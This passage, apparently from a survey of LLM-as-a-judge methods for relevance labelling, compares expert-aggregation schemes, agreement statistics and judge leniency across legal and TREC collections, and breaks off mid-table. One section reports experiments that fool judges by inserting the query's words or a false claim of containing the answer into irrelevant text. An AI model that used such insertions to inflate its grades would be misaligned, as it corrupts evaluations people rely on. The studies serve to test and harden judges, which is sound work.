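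When experts disagree, researchers can take a majority vote, ask another expert to decide, or use the highest grade, as Climate Policy Radar did. The strictest rule is to require unanimity. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how models refine scientific hypotheses, counted an error only if both human raters had flagged it. Researchers can also keep every label and compare the judge with each expert separately.

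Suppose three lawyers label 100 passages as relevant or not, and a judge labels the same passages.

| Lawyers who say "relevant" | Passages | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 0 | 55 | 6 |

A senior lawyer then rereads the 25 disputed passages. She finds that 8 of the 10 passages with two votes are relevant, as are 6 of the 15 with one vote. The judge had accepted 11 of these 14. The last column below shows the average score the three original lawyers would get if tested in the same way as the judge.

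| Reference | Relevant | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's F1 | Lawyers' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade (any lawyer) | 45 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adjudication | 34 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Majority | 30 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| All labels kept | 95 of 300 labels | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

As in the climate example, the judge's F1 depends heavily on the reference, ranging here from 0.60 to 0.80. The judge appears far worse than a lawyer when both are scored against the majority (0.71 versus 0.86), but each lawyer's own vote helped decide that majority. The gap is only 0.02 in the bottom row, where the judge and each lawyer are scored against one other lawyer at a time.

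A majority label can also reflect one person's view. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had three raters, one of whom was the study's author. Another rater agreed with the author so closely that the majority label mostly matched the author's. The study therefore used each of the two independent clinicians separately as a main reference.

Adjudication makes good use of scarce expert time, but the adjudicator should not see the language model's label first. For JurisTCU, an earlier collection of the same court's decisions, one expert reviewed a language model's grades and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators warned that reviewers tend to accept a label unless it is clearly wrong.

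Keeping every label preserves the most information. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, go further and suggest asking each person to mark every answer they consider reasonable. An auditor could then mark both 1 and 2 for an amendment to the rules of procedure. In their test on toxic comments, the usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for such ambiguity.

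Formal tests can also check whether a judge can stand in for an expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each expert in turn and requires it to win against at least half of them. But all the experts must have labelled the same items, which rules out many collections.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one label per item with the judge's. By default, with three labels per item, a judge passes if the swap raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For the three lawyers, disagreement rises from 0.38 to 0.42, which is right at the limit, so the judge would almost certainly fail to stay below it in 95% of samples.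 Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and 71 passed. The test would suit NormasTCU, whose individual labels are public. A pass would show that a judge can replace one member of a panel, but not that it can replace the whole panel.

### Comparing two legal research systems

At Bloomberg Law, Pradhan and colleagues had to decide whether a new RAG system was better than an old one. They had people and language models grade search results from 1 to 4 for 117 real questions from users such as lawyers and librarians. For skewed ratings, they prefer Gwet's AC2 to Krippendorff's alpha, and they recommend rank correlations too. The dispute over AC1 also applies to AC2. Newer models have since replaced all six language models used as judges.

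| Judge | Alpha | AC2, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The two coefficients rank the judges in nearly the same order, with GPT-4o first on both, so using alpha to pick the best judge would have led to the same choice here. The figures are also a poor test of the argument about skew, because they cover the relevance of search results, where Pradhan and colleagues found only mild skew in the ratings. The strongly skewed ratings were for hallucinations, and Pradhan and colleagues report no coefficients for those. They also don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so GPT-4o's level of agreement can't be compared with a human one.

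They compared the two systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the systems' scores on each question, ranks these differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks in favour of each system. If the new system gains 3 points on one question and 2 on another but loses 1 on a third, the sums are 5 and 1. A large imbalance over many questions is unlikely to be due to chance. They compared six qualities, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that count as significant.

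With GPT-4o as the judge, the new system was significantly better on relevance, completeness and correctness. The old one was better on readability and on one of two kinds of hallucination. GPT-4o graded each question ten times and the majority grade counted. This reduces random variation, but neither it nor the significance test accounts for errors that GPT-4o makes every time. For example, GPT-4o may have favoured the new system's answers because GPT-4, a model from the same company, wrote them, and language models can favour text like their own.

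### A newer judge on the auditors' documents

In October 2026, Fernandes and Pereira returned to NormasTCU in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, using Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI had introduced the month before. Jev receives a query, a document and the permitted grades, and returns the grade it chooses with probabilities, without writing any text.

| Auditors' averaged grade | Jev: 0 | Jev: 1 | Jev: 2 |
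|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 197 | 34 |
| 1 | 22 | 71 | 52 |
| 2 | 11 | 51 | 92 |

Jev gave the reference grade to 54.8% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.52. That is close to the best earlier agreement between a judge and a single auditor, but the average of four auditors is a steadier reference. Jev also gave fewer 0s (315) than any auditor. If only a 2 counts as relevant, its precision is 0.52 and its recall is 0.60. If a 1 also counts, its precision is 0.54 and its recall is 0.89.

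Jev's labels ranked the 15 search systems in much the same order as the reference did, with a tau of 0.92 on nDCG and 0.90 on MRR. Fernandes and Pereira did not test precision or recall at 10, the measures on which the earlier judges had done worst.

They also tried Jev on three other Portuguese collections. Kappa was 0.65 on a set of legislative proposals that experts had labelled. It was 0.68 on web passages and 0.82 on JurisTCU, where the reference labels came from language models. The collections differ in other ways too, but there is reason to suspect that the source of the labels matters. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three language-model judges on essays, chatbot replies and similar material. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The 0.82 on JurisTCU may therefore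 reflect how alike the models are more than how well Jev would agree with a lawyer.

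## Passages on the right topic that do not answer the question

Most of the judges described so far accepted too many passages, and many of those they wrongly accepted were about the subject of the question but left out what it asked for. Three passages from TREC's web search data each leave out something different.

| Question | Passage, in paraphrase | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "business architect role definition" | A run of headings on what a business architect does, the definition of the role, the career path and the certifications | The answer. The headings announce a definition, but none follows. |
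| "where does the welsh language originate from" | An encyclopedia entry on the surname Welsh, which goes back to a name for the Celtic Britons | The right entity. It gives the origin of a surname, not of a language. |
| "do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?" | A cook finds lobster tails chewy, claws stringy and knuckles tender | The condition. It compares parts of a lobster, not lobsters of different sizes. |

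The first two examples come from *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 accepted the headings, which contain every word of the question, but the TREC assessor rejected them. Both rejected the surname entry.

The lobster passage comes from *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025). The assessor and a small Llama 3 model both graded it 1, meaning that it is on topic but has no answer. However, both gave a 2 to another passage for the same question, which warns that overcooked tails turn tough and doesn't mention size either. By the grade definitions, that passage should probably get a 1 too, so even the reference labels don't always reflect a missing condition.

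### Shared words and false positives

Alaofi and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, all since replaced by newer ones. The test used 4,222 passages that seven search systems had ranked in their top ten for 129 questions from TREC's 2021 and 2022 tasks. NIST's assessors had judged 33% of them relevant. The table shows five of the larger models with a basic prompt that contained little more than the four grade definitions. Recall and kappa are calculated from the published precision, accuracy and acceptance rates, so their last digits are approximate.

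| Judge | Passages accepted | Precision | Recall | Kappa, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 63% | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

GPT-4's kappa is within the range that earlier studies found between people, yet only 56% of its acceptances were correct, compared with 92% of its rejections. Some of that difference is due to prevalence, because random rejections would have been correct 67% of the time.

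When the researchers read through the errors, they noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often repeated the question's words. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the question's words on average, compared with 74% for those it correctly accepted and 69% for those it correctly rejected. The order was the same for all nine models. A longer journal version of the study, *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), found that the gap between wrongly accepted and correctly rejected passages was statistically significant for every model.

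This does not prove that the words caused the errors, because passages close to the topic naturally use more of the question's words and may be hard to judge for other reasons.

### Inserting the question into text that cannot answer it

Alaofi and colleagues separated the two by adding the question to text that had nothing to do with it. They used nonsense passages of 100 random words and real passages that both the assessor and the judge had rejected, such as the entry on the surname Welsh. They either inserted the whole question at a random point or scattered its words through the text. Neither change supplies an answer, so the correct grade is still 0. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave a grade above 0 under each of three prompts. The second prompt included a request for an explanation before the grade, and the third was adapted from Microsoft's prompt about usefulness for a report.

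| Text given to GPT-4 | Basic prompt | Explanation first | Use in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense with the whole question | 30% | 17% | 11% |
| Nonsense with scattered words | 26% | 6% | 8% |
| Rejected passage with the whole question | 32% | 24% | 40% |
| Rejected passage with scattered words | 46% | 20% | 40% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole question. That is an alarming failure, but the results for real passages matter more because search systems rarely return random words. Those results are milder than they look, since nearly all of the raised grades were 1s, which count as not relevant at the usual cut-off. A RAG filter would therefore have discarded most of these passages. The experiment shows that including the question's words raises grades, but it gives much less evidence that this gets irrelevant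 passages past the filter.

The researchers also added a false claim to the start of each passage, saying that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer, which copies the definition of grade 3. The next table shows each model's average grade across the three prompts. The correct grade is 0.

| Judge | Nonsense with the question | Rejected passage with the question | Rejected passage with the false claim |
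|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Command-R+ | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Command-R | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.65 |

Larger models were mostly unaffected by the false claim, but size poorly predicted results on the keyword tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on both keyword tests in the table, although it was among the worst with the false claim. Kappa had a correlation of −0.68 with the average error on the keyword tests, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation between judges. A developer can run the insertion test directly and cheaply, because the correct grade is known in advance and the nonsense version needs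 no expert labels.

If judges reward shared words, they might also favour search systems that match words. In the journal article, Alaofi and colleagues found that labels from language models raised the scores of traditional keyword systems by nearly twice as much as those of neural systems, which use learned representations of meaning. But the keyword systems were weaker, so they returned more irrelevant passages for a lenient judge to accept. Compared with five neural systems of similar quality, the keyword systems still gained more under most judges, though by a smaller margin, while GPT-4o favoured the neural systems. The researchers acknowledge that five systems are too few to settle the matter. When they analysed all the systems, the type of system still mattered after allowing for quality. But the effect was largest for GPT-4o, so its size doesn't show that judges favour keyword search.

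### Four small open models

Yu and colleagues studied overrating in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 and 2020 TREC passages. Each cell of the table gives the 2019 figure first, then the 2020 figure. Precision and recall are for yes/no labels and are derived from the published error rates and kappas. Those same statistics imply that assessors judged 27% of the 2019 passages and 15% of the 2020 passages relevant.

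| Judge | Overrated, four grades | Underrated, four grades | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, yes/no | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 47%, 45% | 10%, 7% | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 54%, 55% | 10%, 7% | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.29 | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.72, 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50%, 51% | 12%, 8% | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.58 |
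| Gemma-3-4B | 62%, 67% | 8%, 5% | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.38, 0.22 | 0.86, 0.89 |

All four models overrated far more passages than they underrated. Irrelevant passages rarely got a 3 but often got a 1 or a 2. Gemma found nearly nine in ten of the relevant passages from 2020, but almost four in five of the passages it accepted were irrelevant. Llama's errors were more balanced on yes/no labels. It missed about 40% of the relevant passages in both years and still accepted more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, so a model with low recall can also have low precision.

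#### Confidence

The judge's confidence is of little help in catching the errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the label it produced. On the 2019 passages, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.976 when it wrongly accepted one. For Gemma, the figures were 0.987 and 0.989. The largest gap was for Llama on the 2020 passages, where the figures were 0.908 and 0.870.

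Averages this close to 1 could hide a difference among the few labels with lower confidence. Yu and colleagues don't report how well a confidence threshold would separate correct labels from incorrect ones, but nothing in their figures suggests that it would work well. Confidence was more useful in Ni and colleagues' work on climate reports, though they had trained their model for the task, while Yu and colleagues used theirs as released.

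#### Comparing two passages

The models also compared pairs of passages that assessors had graded differently. As in Arabzadeh and Clarke's pairwise method, each model judged every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. On the 2019 passages, 32% to 45% of pairs were ties, depending on the model. Even when one passage had the best grade for its question and the other was not relevant, nearly a third of pairs were ties.

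Yu and colleagues interpret the ties as overrating, in which the judge does not detect that one passage is worse. But a judge that always picked the first passage would also produce only ties, so they may mostly reflect sensitivity to order. Confidence scores did not help here either, since in about three-quarters of the ties both contradictory answers had confidence above 95%.

A better warning sign is a model changing its choice when the order of the passages is reversed. When Qwen chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 93% of the time, and the weakest model was right 85% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders therefore identifies many of the doubtful cases.

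#### Length

To test the effect of length and style, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice barely changed the grades. All the models gave shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening a passage raised its grade if the original grade was low, but sometimes lowered it if the original was high.

The result for shorter versions is more convincing than the result for longer ones. Yu and colleagues chose passages by the judge's first grade, and a passage that starts at 0 can only go up while one that starts at 3 can only go down. Random variation could therefore produce some of the pattern for longer versions. The summaries may also have lost useful detail, since Gemini both wrote them and checked that the meaning was the same.

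### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

Alaofi and colleagues added the question's words to irrelevant text but never added an answer, so they could not compare the effects of the two additions. Yu and colleagues made this comparison by placing one of three sentences at the start of passages that both the assessors and the judge had rejected. The third column gives the altered passages' grades under TREC's definitions.

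| Inserted sentence | Example for "do goldfish grow" | Grade it deserves | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer without the question's words | "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size" throughout their lives, given suitable conditions | 2 | Mostly gave 1s and 2s, and rarely a 3 |
| The question's words without an answer | A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together to illustrate word grouping | 0 | Gemma raised its grades about as much as for a real answer, while Qwen mostly kept to 0 |
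| The question alone | "do goldfish grow" | 0 | Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen changed their grades much less |

Gemma rated passages that repeated the question's words without answering it about as highly as passages that answered it in different words, and it rated the bare question higher than either. This is hard to explain unless Gemma responds strongly to vocabulary. Qwen, the largest of the four models, largely avoided the error, so the effect is common among small models but not inevitable.

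Yu and colleagues also conclude that the judges failed to recognise answers that didn't use the question's words, because the judges seldom gave these passages a 3. This seems too harsh, since each passage had one useful sentence followed by irrelevant text, which fits the definition of grade 2, an answer buried in other material. Only the 1s are clearly too low. The odd wording may explain some of them, because a judge has to identify goldfish as cyprinids to see that the sentence is an answer.

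### Grading four criteria separately

A judge that grades relevance as a whole may give a passage too much credit for being on topic. Farzi and Dietz tried to prevent this by having a model grade four criteria separately, each from 0 to 3. Exactness is how precisely the passage answers the question, and topicality is whether it is about the same subject. Coverage is how much of the passage is about the question and related topics, and contextual fit is whether it provides useful background. Farzi and Dietz then gave the model all four grades in a second prompt and had it assign an overall grade.

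The table compares the overall grades from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters with the assessors' grades for 4,412 pairs from the LLMJudge challenge.

| Judge's grade | Assessor: 0 | Assessor: 1 | Assessor: 2 | Assessor: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 122 | 116 | 97 | 98 |
| 2 | 692 | 682 | 596 | 243 |
| 1 | 409 | 244 | 72 | 26 |
| 0 | 771 | 191 | 43 | 10 |

In 1,009 cases, the judge and the assessor differed by at least two grades, and in 92.2% of those the judge was too lenient. In most of these cases, the assessor graded the passage 0 and the judge graded it 2. Farzi and Dietz looked at some of them and described them as borderline responses that were on topic but omitted important details of the question.

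If grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the judge had a recall of 0.87 but a precision of only 0.39. It accepted 65% of the passages that assessors had graded 1, meaning they were on topic but did not answer the question. Four-grade kappa was 0.18, while the same model with the single UMBRELA prompt had reached 0.19 on the 2023 collection, so separating the criteria did not improve agreement on individual labels. The ranking of search systems was slightly closer to the official one, with a tau of 0.95 compared with 0.93, but the method took more than five times as long to run.

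The choice of criteria probably explains some of the leniency. Only exactness depends on whether the passage contains an answer, and a passage can score well on the other three by staying on topic. The lobster passage about overcooking got a 1 for exactness and a 2 for everything else, so its overall score was 2. The second prompt also told the model to give a 2 if it would use any of the passage's information in an answer, which is an easy standard to meet.

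Farzi and Dietz found that leaving out exactness barely affected the ranking of systems on this collection. Topicality alone gave a slightly higher tau than exactness alone (0.955 compared with 0.932), although exactness did better on the 2019 and 2020 collections. A judge's success at ranking systems therefore seems to be weak evidence that it can detect when a passage lacks the answer.

### Whether judges point to the right text

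A judge can also accept a relevant document for the wrong reason. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, checked this with data from INEX, a series of shared tests in which people read Wikipedia articles and highlighted exactly the relevant text. For 120 queries, three models first labelled whole articles as relevant or not. The prompt included a description and narrative of what the searcher wanted. The irrelevant articles came from different depths of a merged list of search results. The table gives the 2009 figures, and those for 2010 are similar.

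| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted, ranks 1 to 100 | Irrelevant articles accepted, ranks 700 to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 19% | 10% |

All three models made more mistakes near the top of the list, where the irrelevant articles are presumably closest to the topic. But the two OpenAI models were too strict overall and missed around 40% of the relevant articles, so not all language models overrate relevance. The narrative may have made these two stricter, or they may have missed short relevant passages in long articles. The study didn't test the models without the narrative, so it can't show which explanation is right.

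Saha and colleagues also tested whether shared words explain the false positives. For the irrelevant articles near the top of the list, they compared Llama's estimated probability of relevance with BM25, a standard score for how well a document's words match a query. The rank correlation was 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010. They conclude that false positives don't depend strongly on query words, contrary to what Alaofi and colleagues found.

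The two results conflict less than this suggests. Most articles near the top of a search list are there because they match the query well, and a correlation tends to shrink when the cases differ little in this respect. The correlation was also positive, as one would expect if shared words had a modest effect. But the INEX result does rule out word matching as the explanation for most of Llama's errors on these articles.

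In the second part of the test, the models were asked to copy the relevant text from articles that people had marked as relevant. Saha and colleagues scored the copied text by how much of it people had highlighted (precision) and how much of the highlighted text it included (recall). With the examples that gave it the highest recall, Llama had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.71 on the 2009 articles. Its recall was that high partly because it copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72 with a different set of examples. Both models were less precise when the relevant text was in several separate places.

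Llama often labeled the right article as relevant without locating the part that made it relevant. Copying most of an article guarantees high recall, just as labeling every passage as relevant does with yes/no labels.

### Why judges accept these passages

The insertion experiments show that shared words can raise a grade, at least for the older and smaller models, but not how many ordinary errors this causes. The INEX correlation suggests that other causes matter too, and two are plausible.

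One possible cause of these false positives is the vague boundary between grades 1 and 2. If a question is about tough lobsters, a reasonable person could call a passage on overcooked lobster tails "some answer". But if this were the main cause, assessors would have given most of the false positives a 1. They did so for 64% of GPT-3.5's false positives in Faggioli and colleagues' test, but for only half of those in Farzi and Dietz's results, where the rest got a 0. Some of those 0s may be labelling mistakes, but there are 814 of them, and a slight difference over the meaning of "some answer" wouldn't turn a 0 into a 2.

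The judge may also fill in a missing answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a gardener asks how deep to plant tulip bulbs, and a passage says to plant them "at the usual depth for large spring bulbs". A model that learned the depth in training may label the passage as answering the question, although the gardener still has to look it up. In TREC's RAG evaluation, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* found cases where the judge drew inferences that people would consider unwarranted. The reverse also happened, but less often.

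Some prompts encourage this. In their explanation-first prompt, for example, Alaofi and colleagues told the model to rely on its "internal knowledge" and common sense. Most models still had higher precision with that prompt than with the basic one, so either the instruction did little harm or the benefit of explaining outweighed it. None of these studies isolates the effect of prior knowledge. A study could do so by asking about invented people and places, because the model would have no remembered answers to fill in.

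### What the remedies do to precision and recall

Any change that makes a judge stricter will remove some false positives, so a remedy is worth having only if it doesn't also remove too many relevant passages. Many studies report only kappa or tau, neither of which measures that loss separately. Both effects of asking the judge to explain its reasoning first can be calculated from Alaofi and colleagues' figures. In each cell, the first figure is for the basic prompt and the second for the prompt with an explanation.

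| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.90, 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Command-R+ | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.95 |

The same request affected the models differently. In 1,000 passages, Claude 3 Opus would make about 100 fewer wrong acceptances and lose only about 9 right ones, which is a clear improvement. GPT-4 would make about 134 fewer wrong acceptances but lose about 86 right ones. Its kappa rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50, even though it now missed over a third of the relevant passages. GPT-4o became more lenient instead of less. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that made one model more accurate will do the same for another.

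Changing the definition of relevance has a more predictable effect, at least when the new definition is more lenient. Four of these five models had lower precision and higher recall with the prompt about usefulness for a report than with the basic prompt. GPT-4o's precision, for example, fell from 0.69 to 0.63, while its recall rose from 0.67 to 0.78. A stricter definition might do the opposite, but there is little evidence for that. Dewan and colleagues wrote detailed rules that barely changed kappa, and they didn't report precision or recall.

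Describing what the searcher wants in detail can also make judgments stricter. Keller and colleagues note that evaluations with human assessors often include such descriptions, partly to avoid ending up with too many relevant documents. In their own test, though, a written description helped the judge mainly when its author had seen one relevant and one irrelevant passage. A detailed description is also not enough for every model. In the INEX results, Llama had the full narrative and still accepted 70% of the top-ranked irrelevant articles.

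Requiring the judge to quote the answer could help identify passages that don't contain one. The INEX study is the closest test of this idea here, but it asked for quotations only from relevant articles, so it can't show how many non-answers the requirement would catch. It does show two likely problems. Llama's quotations were often so long that they would be weak evidence that a passage contained an answer. GPT-4.1 mini sometimes replied that an article contained no relevant information when people had highlighted some. These replies, each of which would be a false negative, occurred for between 0.4% and 7% of the 2009 articles, depending on the examples in the prompt.

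Choosing better examples can make quotations more precise. Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the articles on which Llama and GPT-4.1 mini had done worst. Its precision was 0.25 with the best of the original sets of examples, and 0.34 with examples in which only a small part of the article was relevant. Presumably the model learned from those examples that most of an article on the right subject can be irrelevant. About two-thirds of the text it copied was still irrelevant.

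Separate criteria might work better if a passage needed at least a 2 for exactness to be accepted, however high its topic grade. This rule would exclude both lobster passages, including the one that the assessor graded 2. It would therefore lower recall by the assessor's standard, but it would arguably apply the written definition more faithfully. Farzi and Dietz combined the grades in other ways but did not test this rule.

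All the keyword experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 or small open models, and the 2026 journal article tests the same nine models as the original study. They therefore do not show whether the frontier models of 2026 respond to shared words in the same way. GPT-4o's strong results suggest that this weakness may fade. Leniency towards documents on the right topic has lasted longer, since both GPT-5 mini and Jev judged the Brazilian legal documents more generously than the auditors did.

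## Disputed false positives: when the human label may be wrong or missing

Counting false positives assumes that the expert label is correct. That assumption is safe in insertion experiments like those of Yu and colleagues, which show that language-model judges overrate passages whose correct grade is known in advance. In ordinary test data, an apparent false positive may be a relevant passage that an assessor misread or that no assessor saw. Both cases make a judge look more lenient than it is.

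### Ninety-four passages with a 0 from people and a 3 from GPT-5.1

Benescu and de Jong had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grade the 2019 TREC passages twice, once with reasoning before the grade and once without. The assessors' average grade was 0.79, while the model's was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to 94 passages that assessors had graded 0, about twice as many as it did without reasoning. Benescu and de Jong conclude that the assessors were wrong on 89 of the 94. In their view, assessors, like search systems based on similarity, overlook passages that answer a question without resembling it.

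They print shortened versions of 11 of the 89, taken from the first queries in alphabetical order. The table's last column gives the grade each printed text seems to deserve under TREC's definitions.

| Question | Passage, in paraphrase | Fair grade |
|---|---|---|
| "difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger" | The McDouble costs less and has only a single cheese slice | 3 |
| "definition declaratory judgment" | A court judgment that settles the parties' rights without ordering anything or awarding damages | 3 |
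| "difference between rn and bsn" | Graduates have a BSN but must pass state exams to become an RN | 3 |
| "exons definition biology" | A portion of DNA that codes for a section of mature messenger RNA | 3 |
| "is cdg airport in main paris" | It is near Roissy, 25 km north-east of Paris | 3 |
| "cost of interior concrete flooring" | Polished concrete costs £20 to £150 per square metre | 2 |
| "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy" | High blood pressure can thicken the heart's muscular wall | 2 |
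| "axon terminals or synaptic knob definition" | A description of the small bulges at the end of an axon, which stops before naming them | 2 |
| "do goldfish grow" | "Average ones" are four to six inches long and can reach seven | Depends on what the "ones" are |
| "how long is life cycle of flea" | Adults live 7 to 10 days and lay eggs on moist soil | 0 or 1 |
| "example of monotonic function" | A percentage that rose "monotonically" from one election to the next | 0 or 1 |

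The first five are well supported. The grades for the McDouble question are hard to defend, because an assessor gave a 2 to the passage about Manhattan prices and a 0 to this one, which names the missing slice of cheese. The airport passage gives the distance that both researchers in Parry and colleagues' study required for a high grade.

The next three passages contain part of an answer. One, for example, covers polished concrete, which is only one kind of concrete floor, and the printed heart passage doesn't single out the left ventricle. The assessor's 0 is too low for these passages and the model's 3 is too high. Benescu and de Jong's count has no category for cases where both are wrong, because it counts each disagreement as an error by only one of them.

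The last two look like mistakes by the model. Someone who wants an example of a monotonic function probably expects something like y = 2x. The election figures technically form one, but the passage uses the word in passing and never mentions functions. The flea passage gives the lifespan of an adult, which is only one stage of the life cycle, and it may not be about fleas. Fleas usually lay their eggs on the animals they feed on, while fungus gnats, a pest of houseplants, lay theirs in moist soil.

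Several of the printed texts never name their subject, perhaps because splitting the web page into passages removed the heading. This may explain some of the assessors' zeros. A searcher who has just typed "exons" will probably recognise the definition, but an assessor can reasonably require the word to appear. That requirement would have led to the right label in the flea example, where GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to a passage that mentions "adults" without naming the animal, despite instructions to ignore outside knowledge.

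Benescu and de Jong seem to have applied their standard unevenly when they conceded five cases to the assessors. Two are passages on lipopolysaccharides, which are molecules in bacterial membranes, for the query "lps laws definition". The searcher probably meant the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, a California law on involuntary psychiatric treatment, so these are clear errors by the model. But another is a passage about why the United States entered the First World War, which mentions two of the usual reasons, Germany's submarine warfare and the Zimmermann Telegram. Benescu and de Jong count it against the model because it doesn't fully answer the question. By that standard, the heart and concrete passages should count against the model too.

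On this reading, the assessors' label of 0 was too low for at least 8 of the 11 passages, and the model's label of 3 was right for about 5. The examples support the claim that assessors missed good passages, but they don't support a rate of 89 in 94. The 11 passages also come from one end of the alphabet, so they are a poor basis for estimating the true rate.

Benescu and de Jong don't say who re-read the 94 passages or whether that person could see the labels. Hiding the labels would have made little difference, because every passage in the set had a 0 from an assessor and a 3 from the model, and anyone who knew how the set was chosen knew both labels. The grades in the table above have the same weakness.

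Even if all 89 were assessors' mistakes, they would account for little of the gap between GPT-5.1 with reasoning and the assessors, whose grades are 0.44 lower on average. Raising 89 passages from 0 to 3 adds 267 points, or about 0.03 of a grade per pair over the 9,260 pairs. Most of the gap therefore comes from other disagreements, including the many passages that assessors graded 0 and the model graded 1. Benescu and de Jong don't report re-reading those passages. They say their results suggest, but don't definitively show, that such models can outperform human labels, and they leave re-annotation by trained people to future work.

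### Passages that nobody labelled

A label can also be missing. Assessors read only a small part of a large collection, and many evaluations treat the unread passages as not relevant. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) studies how these gaps affect tests of conversational RAG. It cites a 2025 study in which Orion Weller and colleagues examined unjudged passages in the top ten results for the 2019 TREC questions. Of those passages, 50% were relevant when an older model ranked the results, compared with 86% to 88% for newer models that reason before ranking. Missing labels therefore penalize better systems more, which is one reason researchers have used language-model judges to fill gaps in TREC's labels.

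Kochergin and Konovalov studied whether a RAG system declines to answer when it should. To score this, testers need to know whether the documents the system retrieved (its context) contain the answer. One shortcut is to rely on existing labels and assume that a context without a gold passage lacks the answer.

In one of their examples, a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars. One retrieved document explains that the meter uses an enzyme that responds only to D-glucose. The dataset marks this document as a negative, although the gold document, which the search missed, contains identical text. Under the shortcut, a system would lose credit for answering correctly and gain credit for declining.

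The main test used RECOR, a dataset of conversations on subjects such as medicine, law and drones. It covered 858 turns, each with gold passages and a reference answer. Four search systems each supplied five documents per turn. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then judged whether each set of five documents supported the core of the reference answer, labeling it "yes", "partial" or "no". Precision in the table is the share of contexts the shortcut flagged that lack the answer, excluding the partial ones.

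| Search system | nDCG, first ten results | Contexts without a gold passage | Share of those with the answer | Precision of the shortcut |
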